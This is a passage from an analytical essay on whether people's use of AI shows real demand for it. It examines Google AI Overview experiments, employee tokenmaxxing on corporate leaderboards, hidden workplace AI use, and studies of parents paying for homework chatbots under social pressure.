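People without overviews visited more pages, but they were no more likely than people with overviews to hit the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the pages, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the study's June revision. This is evidence against the argument that overviews save people from visiting useless pages.

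The study can't rule out a small benefit. Someone who saves ten seconds on a few searches a day may benefit without raising their rating of Google from 4 to 5, and nobody asked participants what they would pay to keep the overviews. All the participants used desktop computers. People searching on a phone, where opening several websites is more of a nuisance, may value a summary more.

Agarwal and Sen sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode for every search. Many more of this group dropped out, even though they lost their bonus if they removed the extension early. Some installed other extensions that added "udm=14" to their searches, which brings up a plain page of web links. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than people with ordinary Google. The people who hated AI Mode most had probably already left by then.

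This is a rare case of people going to some trouble to refuse an AI feature. But having to use AI Mode to look up a shop's opening hours is very different from choosing it for a complicated question. The refusals show that people don't want it for everything, but a great many may still want it for some tasks.

### People who switched search engines

Some people have avoided Google's AI by switching to another search engine. In May 2026, Google announced new AI search features at I/O, its annual developer conference. Over the next six days, US installs of the app for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, averaged 18% above the week before, according to DuckDuckGo figures reported by PPC Land. The analytics firm Apptopia separately estimated that the app's average daily downloads rose 29% in the United States and 12% worldwide.

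DuckDuckGo also has a version of its search page without AI, and visits to it grew by an average of 22.7% from one week to the next (Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs*). These visits are better evidence of what people think of AI answers than the installs are. People may install DuckDuckGo for privacy, but those who choose the page without AI could have used the same search engine with it.

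But DuckDuckGo has only about 2% of the American search market, and an 18% rise in new installs is a much smaller percentage rise in users. The people who switched were those annoyed enough to act in the week of the announcement. Their choices show that some people strongly dislike AI in search, but not how common a milder dislike is among the people who stayed with Google.

The behavior of other self-selected users suggests the opposite. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the technology writer Anil Dash, who accepts that much of AI's adoption may come from "default bundling", but notes that chatbot apps are at the top of app stores nearly every day because people choose to download them. These downloads show that many people do want AI, but not whether they want it above their search results.

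### Google's reply, and how to test it

Google responds that people search more when they have AI. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that "People love our AI experiences like AI Mode and AI Overviews" and that they were coming back to Search more. Alphabet attributed "meaningful query growth" to the overviews in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), with a larger effect among younger people. By October 2026, the number of searches was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, which Pichai credited to the company's investment in AI (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

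Growth in searches is a better argument than the number of users, because people who can't remove a feature can still decide how often to search. But searches can grow for other reasons. Pichai said in July that use of Search had reached a record during the football World Cup. Worse answers can also increase searches, because someone who gets a useless summary may have to reword their question and search again.

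In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people without overviews made about 5 fewer searches over two weeks than the others, who averaged 98. The difference was far from statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts Google's claim. Google could settle the question by hiding the overviews from a random sample of users for several months and publishing the results.

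The most useful outcome would be how often people came back on separate occasions, since rewording a failed search adds to the number of searches but not to the number of visits. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) used sessions per user as a reference point in 12 experiments to check a new measure of success. The new measure counts "good abandonment", when someone leaves without clicking because they already have their answer. In one experiment, clicks improved while predicted good abandonment fell, and in another the reverse happened, so clicks alone would have been misleading. According to the paper, agreement between the new measure and sessions per user doesn't prove that either one captures satisfaction.

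Asking people how satisfied they are also has problems. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a search company that put a pop-up questionnaire under its AI overviews, asking for a rating out of five. People who scroll past an overview will probably ignore the questionnaire too. And someone can give an overview 4 out of 5 while thinking the ordinary results would have been just as good.

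Companies can withhold an AI feature from some users. Before the Washington Post launched AI answers in its search in 2024, it randomly assigned readers to see them or not. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed 37,561 of these readers, of whom 26,639 got ordinary results.

An off switch would provide even better evidence if Google also randomized the default setting. Suppose everyone had a switch that started on for a random half of users and off for the rest. If 90% of the first group left the overviews on and 20% of the second group turned them on, then about 20% of people want the overviews enough to change a setting, about 10% dislike them enough to do so, and the other 70% would keep whichever setting they were given. Google could truthfully report an uptake of 90% or 20%, depending on which default it chose for everyone.

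## Employees who use AI because their employer counts it

Employees can usually choose whether to open an AI tool, unlike people who search with Google, who see AI Overviews whether they want them or not. But their employer may be counting how much they use it. In early 2026, several large technology companies had leaderboards that ranked staff by the number of tokens they used. Some employees began using as many as they could, regardless of what their work required, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing.

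### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta employees were competing for the title of "Token Legend". One of them had built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's model Claude, which listed the top 250 users among more than 85,000 employees. The company used more than 60 trillion tokens in total over a recent 30-day period.

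That is about 700 million tokens per employee, but use varied widely. The highest-ranked user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. Munis calculates that this person alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The company's total bill can only be estimated. At Munis's price, it would be about $300 million. Gergely, in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thinks Meta probably gets a discount and may have paid more than $100 million.

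The leaderboard went down two days after the story appeared. Meta said the employee who built it had decided to take it down and the company hadn't asked for this. Staff had reason to care about their ranking. According to Business Insider, Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, had said in 2025 that the company would expect "AI-driven impact" from its staff the following year. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta factored AI usage into performance reviews. Impact and usage differ, since an engineer can do something valuable with very few tokens, but a manager can look up a token count much more easily than judge impact.

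The Financial Times reported in May that Amazon employees were running an internal tool called MeshClaw on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. One told the paper that there was "just so much pressure to use these tools". Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The company told staff that their token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews. But several employees told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

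In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, employees admit to cheating to raise their rank on KiroRank, a leaderboard for Amazon's coding platform. One did so after managers said the employee wasn't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that the managers said this in a performance review, and that the employee called gaming the ranking "the most fun I've had at work".

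Amazon shut down KiroRank, its internal AI leaderboard, on 29 May. That week Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", the Financial Times reported. Treadwell said that the leaderboard was well intentioned but had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon's official announcement, however, said that KiroRank was closing because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. A spokesperson told the press that it was an informal tracker that a group of employees had built (Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026)).

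### What a worker's use reveals

Gergely also spoke to a software engineer at Microsoft, which has had its own token leaderboard since January. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and didn't want colleagues to think they used too little AI. So they asked AI questions about code when looking up the answers in the documentation would have been ten times faster. They had AI build prototypes of features they never meant to work on, then threw the prototypes away. They also gave AI tasks that it failed at and that they could have done much faster by hand.

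This engineer's high token count is almost no evidence that they wanted to use AI, although someone who saw only the count would conclude that they liked it a great deal. Nobody had deceived them about the tool, and unlike the programmers in METR's first trial, they knew when it was slowing them down. They used it anyway because they wanted to protect their reputation and keep their job.

It doesn't take much pressure to make employees use AI just to meet a target, because they don't pay for it. An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely that a program on people's computers showed their AI spending next to the minimum the company expected, which at one point was $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some engineers met the minimum by asking the tools for software unrelated to their jobs. Such a request takes a minute, Salesforce pays for the tokens and the engineer's time, and the engineer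 avoids an awkward conversation, so even slight worry about that conversation might be enough to prompt it.

An engineer who loves Claude Code and one who never wants to use it again will therefore both spend $170. Reaching the minimum has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does a renewal by one of the photo company's deceived customers. Staying below the minimum is better evidence of what an engineer wants, because it means taking a risk to avoid the tool, or at least not making the effort to fake usage.

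An employer may require its staff to use an AI tool, just as it may require a uniform, but compliance doesn't show that they like either. As with any software that managers buy for their staff, the purchase is evidence only of what the managers think. If managers also reward use, employees' use is mainly evidence of what they believe their managers want.

Amazon's assurance about performance reviews didn't settle whether employees used AI because they wanted to, because their behavior depends on what they expect to happen if they don't use it, whatever the official policy is.

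### When the count becomes a target

Managers can misread the figures too. A company might reasonably start counting tokens to find out who has discovered good uses for AI. Suppose 20 of its 100 engineers have found some and use 10 million tokens a month each, while the other 80 use 1 million each, so the manager can see whom to learn from. Then the company sets a minimum of 10 million, and the 80 make up the difference with throwaway projects. Total use rises from 280 million tokens a month to a billion, but nobody is getting more useful work out of AI, and the manager can no longer tell the two groups apart by their token counts.

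This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The token count was informative only because people had no reason to use tokens except to get something done.

A target based on colleagues' spending can be worse than a fixed one because it rises as people try to beat it. According to Gergely's source, many Salesforce engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone spent 5% more each month than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if no one found a new use for AI.

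Judging employees by how much they use AI repeats an old mistake. Jake Paul, an analyst interviewed by SHRM, an association for human resources managers, says IBM spent decades judging engineers by the number of lines of code they wrote, and got bloated software. In June Paul predicted that within a year many large companies would rate staff on AI fluency, based on some measure of usage. By December companies were adding AI to their year-end reviews, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). One of them, the cybersecurity company Mimecast, grades employees on AI but gives no credit for saving time.

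A decent argument for counting AI use is that it encourages people to try the tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the reported incentives at Amazon didn't sound healthy, but that most people won't try anything new without an incentive. Conaway (2026) makes a similar point in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research group that studies software teams. About 30% of developers trust AI's output little or not at all, and a leaderboard may get some of them to try it. Conaway still thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. Some developers have reportedly kept their best prompts from colleagues to outrank them, so the company learns less from its best users.

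If Luria is right, some people who started using AI to raise their ranking will have found that they liked it. Continued use after nobody was counting would be good evidence of that. Meta and Amazon could compare each employee's use before and after the leaderboards closed, but neither seems to have published such a comparison.

Shopify's experience suggests that a count of AI use can remain useful if somebody checks what employees used the AI for. The company built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing, so an engineer who had been wasting tokens would have had to explain it. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar told Gergely that he learned more from seeing who had the highest cost per token than from seeing who spent the most overall, because people with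 expensive tokens were doing in-depth work.

### What companies did when the bills arrived

Employers, rather than employees, pay for tokens, and by spring they had noticed the cost. Uber had ranked its engineers on leaderboards and encouraged them to use AI as much as possible. In April its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". The site wrote that this had taken a few months, while later reports said four months or a single quarter. In May Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rise in AI use with more useful features for customers, which made the costs "harder to justify" (The Information).

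Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month (Rogelberg, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta and Walmart among the other companies limiting AI use. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, 2026). A company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

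Uber's cuts suggest that the company does want AI. A company that thought tokens were worthless wouldn't let each employee spend up to $18,000 a year on them. If Uber's budget ran out in four months while spending was rising, then by April the company was spending at least three times its planned monthly amount. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that Uber's total AI spending has been stable since then. Uber's managers saw the bill, publicly doubted whether it was worth it, and went on paying about as much, which is much better evidence of demand than anything on the leaderboards.

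Uber's usage figures are less helpful. Weekly requests to AI agents have grown 9.4 times since February, but the cost per request on the same model has fallen by only about a third from its April peak, enough to pay for roughly 1.5 times as many requests on the same budget. Much of the growth must therefore have come before April or gone to cheaper models, which Uber now uses for smaller tasks. Naga said costs had fallen without any restriction on access (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*), but the cap in June presumably helped reduce them.

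Spending is generally a better measure of demand than token use. Rogelberg cites a Bain finding that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, so companies were using 5.5 times as many tokens but spending only about 2.75 times as much. Some of that use was also for simple tasks. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked audio in which someone at the consulting firm Accenture says that turning PDFs into slides is a big source of token use.

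A company's spending on AI can be misleading evidence of demand when the company has other reasons to spend. Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI and sell it to others, so they may want their staff to be seen using it. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted data from employees' use to train its next coding model. But Luria doubts that the technology giants account for a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, which in May was running at more than $70 billion a year. Most of that revenue came from customers without such motives, though some of them also had leaderboards.

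### How much use at work is compulsory?

The companies in these stories are unusual, and surveys suggest that most people who use AI at work aren't required to. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* describes a 2026 survey of 2,078 American workers in which only 6% said their employer required them to use AI, while 38% used it every day. Even if all of that 6% used it daily, they would be less than a sixth of daily users.

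Estimates of how many workers are expected to use AI depend heavily on the survey's wording. When Omni Calculator surveyed 918 employed Americans in 2026, 64% had AI tools that their employer provided or approved, and 42% said using them was optional. That leaves about 22% whose employer expected it. In an older survey of 1,047 professionals by Howdy, a hiring platform, 51% said their employer officially expected them to use AI, and another 24% said it did so unofficially (Macao News). The Microsoft engineer was probably responding to an unofficial expectation, which a question about requirements would miss.

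Half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told their employees, according to a report described by Dobson (2026) in *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’*. Employees who don't know about a requirement can't be using AI because of it, so their use is better evidence of what they want.

Many workers who have AI tools available choose not to use them. Of these, 46% say they prefer their current way of working, and about four in ten cite ethical objections (LatestLY). When workers can refuse this easily, use by their colleagues is reasonably good evidence that those colleagues find AI worth using. A mandate would remove that evidence. When Resume Now asked workers how they would feel if they had to use AI every day, 33% were positive, 29% negative and the rest neutral. After a year of compulsory use, the company's usage figures would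 look the same for all three groups.

### Workers who hide what they do

Official figures can also understate demand, because many people use AI at work without telling anyone. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey of office workers, which found that 75% used AI at work and that 78% of these brought their own tools. About half were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and about half worried that using it made them look replaceable.

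Employees who use AI despite fearing that it will count against them are doing almost the reverse of tokenmaxxing. They must expect to get something out of it, so their use is strong evidence that they want the tool. It may not be good for their employer, who bears the consequences if they paste confidential documents into a chatbot or hand in work they haven't checked.

The 2024 figures are old, and Microsoft sells AI, but newer surveys also find a lot of use that employers didn't organise. In February 2026 Gallup polled 23,717 American employees, and 41% said their organisation had adopted AI. Half of the employees used it at work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. So at least 9% of employees, or nearly a fifth of those who used AI, did so without knowing of any adoption by their employer. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace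 tool* (2026) found that people who pay for their own subscription are more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, but less likely than those whose employer pays. The people who pay for themselves are the most informative group, because they chose the product, pay for it and do the work with it.

People seem to hide different things depending on what they think their employer wants. In September 2026 Visier, a company that sells workforce analytics, surveyed 1,000 American workers, and 48% admitted to exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or managers (McEachran (2026), in *Faking it*). Visier's head of research said this was more likely where employers had AI mandates. In Omni Calculator's survey, 26% had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work. The leaders who pushed AI hardest were among the most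 likely to avoid it secretly.

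## Parents who buy AI for homework because other families do

Parents who pay for a chatbot to help with their children's homework choose it freely, spend their own money, and may know quite well what it does. No employer tells them to buy it, and no leaderboard ranks families by how much they use it. Most of the earlier reasons for doubting that uptake shows what people want therefore don't apply. But a subscription may be worth buying only because other children have one, in which case sales don't show that parents are glad the product exists.

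In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. Their two main experiments, run online in spring 2025, had 1,992 participants in the United States, Canada and Britain. The best-known figures come from the first, which had 993 American parents.

### What parents would give up for a subscription

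The researchers asked each parent the most they would pay for a three-month Claude Pro subscription, worth $60, for their teenager to use for schoolwork. Claude Pro is an ordinary chatbot without the restrictions that stop some educational tools from simply giving students the answers.

One participant in 100 would win either the subscription or an amount of money that a computer drew at random. A winner who had stated more than that amount would get the subscription, and any other winner would get the money. Under this rule, parents do best by stating what the subscription is really worth to them. Suppose it is worth $25 to a parent. If they state $10 and the computer draws $15, they get $15 when they would rather have had the subscription. If they state $50 and the computer draws $40, they get the subscription and miss out on $40. Stating $25 avoids both mistakes. The rule is hard to grasp,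 though, and the researchers excluded the half of the parents who failed a question about how it worked.

Each parent gave four answers, for scenarios in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told them that only the answer for the scenario closest to the true share would count. On average, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. It was roughly $17 in the 20% scenario and $28 in the 80% scenario, an increase of over 60%.

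Seeing four scenarios side by side may have prompted parents to give four different answers, so in a smaller experiment, 186 parents saw only one scenario each. Those who saw the 20% scenario would pay $17.98 on average, and those who saw the 80% scenario would pay $26.02. This rise of about 45% is smaller than the one in the larger experiment, but it still suggests that parents were responding to what other families did.

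Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, the working paper that preceded the article, report details that make the experiment less like a real purchase. In nearly every region, more than 70% of the participants' teenagers already used AI at least rarely, so only the answer for the 80% scenario was likely to count. Parents don't seem to have known this, since they thought all four scenarios fairly likely. (A Pew survey reported by Angelo (2026), in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, found that more than half of teenagers use AI for schoolwork specifically.) Claude subscriptions also couldn't be given as gifts, so winners received $60 and a sign-up link. If parents had expected cash, they should all have stated the full $60, so the average of about $23 suggests that they were thinking about the subscription.

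Even in the 80% scenario, the average parent would pay less than half the normal price. Most families could already use a free chatbot, so these amounts show what parents thought a better one was worth, and refusing to pay wouldn't have kept a child away from AI.

### What a warning about learning changed

All the parents in the first experiment read that AI helps students do better at writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read that high school students in a field experiment who had used GPT for learning later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. The finding came from a study of maths students in Turkey, where the drop was 17%.

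On average, the warning moved parents from expecting AI to improve students' skills to expecting it to harm those skills. Among parents who hadn't read the warning, 44% said they would prefer it "if no student was allowed to use AI tools", compared with 57% of those who had. Yet the warning lowered willingness to pay by only 36 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from $2.55 less to $1.83 more.

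This last result depends on how the researchers presented the information. In the second experiment, parents did not read about the short-term benefits, and the warning lowered their willingness to pay by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. It also weakened the influence of other families. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI, willingness to pay rose by about $1.40 instead of $2.10. A later experiment added a stronger warning, from a summary of a policy report, which also reduced demand. Another, with 410 parents, again found almost no effect. So parents sometimes respond to bad news about AI, but there is better support for the finding that demand rises with use by other teenagers, which happened in every experiment that measured it.

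Summaries of the research disagree about how many parents feared their child would fall behind. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from a German research cluster involved in the study, puts it at around 20% of parents, which sounds like a fifth of everyone who took part. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* correctly applies the figure to parents who supported a ban but let their own child use AI. The researchers asked the 458 such parents in the first experiment to explain why in their own words. Fear of their child falling behind was the most common reason, given by 20.1% of them, or about 92 people. That is 9% of all 993 parents. Others wrote that their child used AI only outside schoolwork, or only in limited ways, or that they couldn't control what their child did.

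Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20% as a minimum, because people who write only a sentence or two may leave out some of their reasons. But their category was broad enough to include a parent who wrote that AI is now so common that a teenager should know how to use it. That parent may simply have wanted their child to learn a useful skill.

The published figures imply that about 500 of the 993 parents preferred that no student use AI, and that in about 92% of these families the teenager used it anyway. In the other families, about 97% did. Teenagers in the other families were therefore only about 1.06 times as likely to use AI, so a teenager's use of it is almost no evidence of whether the parent would rather that no student did.

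### How two families can both buy what neither wants

Suppose two families have children in the same class. If neither family uses AI for homework, each has a payoff of 0. If only one uses it, its child gets ahead and its payoff is 2, while the other child falls behind and that family's payoff is −3. If both use it, neither child gets ahead, both learn less, and each family's payoff is −1.

| This family's payoff | Other family doesn't use AI | Other family uses AI |
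|---|---|---|
| If it uses AI | 2 | −1 |
| If it doesn't | 0 | −3 |

Each family does better by using AI, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the other family doesn't use AI, and −1 instead of −3 if the other family does. So both use it and end up with −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither used it. The same thing happens to the two prisoners who confess in the prisoner's dilemma, and to the households who all switch to the big store and lose their town centre.

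An economist who saw only the purchases would think that AI had made these families better off. If the payoffs are in money, each family gains 2 by using AI when the other does, so consumer surplus as usually measured would total 4. But together the two families are 2 worse off than if nobody in the class used AI. Neither has made a mistake, and their choices correctly show that they prefer −1 to −3, but neither family could get 0 by its own choice alone.

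Parents may keep using AI for homework even after learning that it is harmful. Suppose two families read that it damages learning more than they thought, which lowers the payoff from using it by 1. Each family still does better by using AI than by not using it, but each now gets −2, so both have more reason to want a ban. They would both stop only if the payoff from using it fell by more than 2.

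However, the same news should reduce what each family would pay for AI from 2 to 1. The game therefore explains the second experiment, in which the warning lowered willingness to pay, better than the first, in which it hardly did. The working paper's formal model can account for the first result only by adding the assumption that a child's skills are worth less when other students' skills have also declined, so parents have less to lose by letting their own child's skills slip. This could cancel out the drop in willingness to pay, but the experiment provides no evidence that it did.

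In this game, a family would also pay up to 2 for AI whether or not the other family used it, whereas real parents would pay more when more teenagers used it. Demand rises in this way only if other people's use hurts those without AI more than those with it. If the only family without AI got −5 instead of −3, using AI would be worth 2 when the other family didn't use it and 4 when it did.

Rising demand doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off. People will also pay more for a telephone once their friends have one, and they are usually glad that telephones exist. To show that families are stuck with something they don't want, researchers need evidence that those families would prefer nobody to have it.

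Some parents may be in a situation that is easier to escape. In another experiment, 200 parents read the warning about learning, and most said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't. For these parents, being the only family with AI would be worth less than 0. Two such families could agree not to use it, and neither would be tempted to cheat. In the original game, each family could gain 2 by secretly breaking such an agreement, so someone would have to enforce it.

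### Valuing a product with everyone else on it, and with everyone off it

A product market trap is a market in which people buy or use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Three of the economists who studied the parents had already developed a test for such traps. With another colleague, they applied it to TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), which the American Economic Review published in 2025.

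Researchers recruited more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The final sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers first asked how much money each user would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Each person accepted or refused a series of offers until the researchers knew their answer to within $20. The researchers then asked how much each user would need if they had also offered the other participating students at the university money to leave.

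Finally, they asked users to choose whether all participating students at their university, themselves included, would deactivate their accounts or keep them. Users who wanted everyone to deactivate then had to say how much money they would give up to make it happen. In the table, a negative amount means that the average user would pay to have everyone deactivate.

| Average amount users would need to be paid for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
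|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| To leave when other students have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| For all participating students to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would thus want $55 to leave while others stay, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Together, these amounts mean that being left out is $79 worse for the average user than nobody having TikTok. In the game, the corresponding loss is 3, the difference between being in a class without AI and being the only family without it. The estimate that Americans get $172 billion a year from AI is like the first row of the table, because it holds other people's use fixed.

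The second row suggests that an agreement to leave TikTok would be hard to keep. Even when other students had offers to leave, the average user wanted $39 to leave too. If everyone agreed to leave, many would want to go back, just as a family could gain 2 by secretly using AI.

The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. On TikTok, 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave, compared with 46% on Instagram, where the median user still valued keeping the platform at $10. But when asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Four weeks without TikTok on one campus is very different from a world without it, so the two questions could get different answers. Still, it is odd that they rank the platforms in opposite orders, which is a reason not to rely too much on the exact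 figures.

The researchers also asked students about navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, students preferred keeping these apps to having everyone lose them, and only 5% preferred a world without them. So the questions don't make every product look like a trap, and the students weren't just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

Among users who wanted a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out. A third of this TikTok group mentioned addiction, which would be a problem even if nobody else used the app.

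The researchers never carried out the mass deactivation. They had said they would do it at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students, but they never came close to that share. They acknowledge that this may be close to deceiving the participants. Students in the Instagram and navigation groups put the likelihood of a mass deactivation at about 45% on average, so most of them probably took the choice fairly seriously.

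The sample is a bigger problem because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who liked the apps most were probably more likely to refuse. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The averages may therefore make the platforms look worse than they are for students in general, although many who refused also wished Instagram didn't exist.

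In a market like this, rapid user growth is also weaker evidence of what people want. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that the first people to join a platform usually like it for its own sake, but as it grows, more people join because staying out has become unpleasant. A company can also win these later users without improving its product, by making life harder for non-users. TikTok, for example, doesn't show video comments to people without an account. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

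### Could parents be learning from one another?

Parents might pay more for AI when other teenagers use it because they take this as a sign that it works, just as someone might pick the busier of two unfamiliar restaurants. If so, their higher willingness to pay would reflect a better opinion of the product.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran two experiments to test this. They reasoned that parents who became more impressed by AI would be less likely to support a ban. In the first, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was 2 percentage points higher in the 80% scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 points lower to 16 points higher.

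In the second, the researchers told 674 American parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in earlier survey results from their state used AI. Both statements were true of some group of respondents. Parents who saw the higher figure rated the quality of Claude Pro only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was 3 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and these parents also didn't rate knowing how to use AI as significantly more important for their child's future.

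Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that these results rule out learning as the explanation, which seems too strong. The higher figure raised parents' estimates of how many teenagers used AI by only 15 points on average, whereas the scenarios that raised willingness to pay by $11 differed by 60 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions of quality.

Support for a ban is also a poor test, because parents who are worried about competition have more reason to want a ban when more children use AI. If some parents were learning that AI is good while others grew more worried, the two effects on support could cancel out. The quality ratings don't have this problem, and they make it unlikely that learning explains most of the increase, though it could explain some.

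### What parents mean when they support a ban

The evidence that parents are in a trap depends heavily on the question about a ban, which is weaker than the questions about money in the social media study. Parents answered yes or no, and saying yes committed them to nothing. Nobody asked how much they would pay to remove AI from every child's homework, including their own child's.

People can easily say yes to such a question for reasons unrelated to competition. They might think AI encourages cheating, dislike technology companies, or remember their own schooldays fondly. They might also want to protect other people's children from something they trust their own child to use sensibly. In a survey for the social media study, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Some may feel pressure to keep up with their friends,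 but others may find the yearly launches tiresome.

A general dislike of AI doesn't seem to explain the parents' answers, though. In a further experiment, 202 parents considered two educational products: Khanmigo, which guides students through problems, and Photomath, which solves problems for them. Parents would pay more for either product when more teenagers used it, and the increase was similar for both. But 56% supported a ban on maths solvers like Photomath, while 39% supported a ban on the tutoring system. Parents evidently considered how each product affects learning, and many objected most to the kind that does the work for the student.

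Parents, like managers who buy software for their staff, are choosing for someone else. A teenager might value a chatbot far more than their parent does because it saves an evening's work, or might resent having to keep up with classmates who use one. The researchers also couldn't ensure that teenagers would use the subscription for schoolwork.

In the first experiment, 77.6% of parents agreed that AI would help their child now but that they worried about its long-term effects. Parents who pay for it weigh their child's grades this year against skills the child may need for decades. They may be good judges of this, and they usually care a great deal about getting it right. But their payments can't show whether they chose well, and none of these experiments included the teenagers' views.
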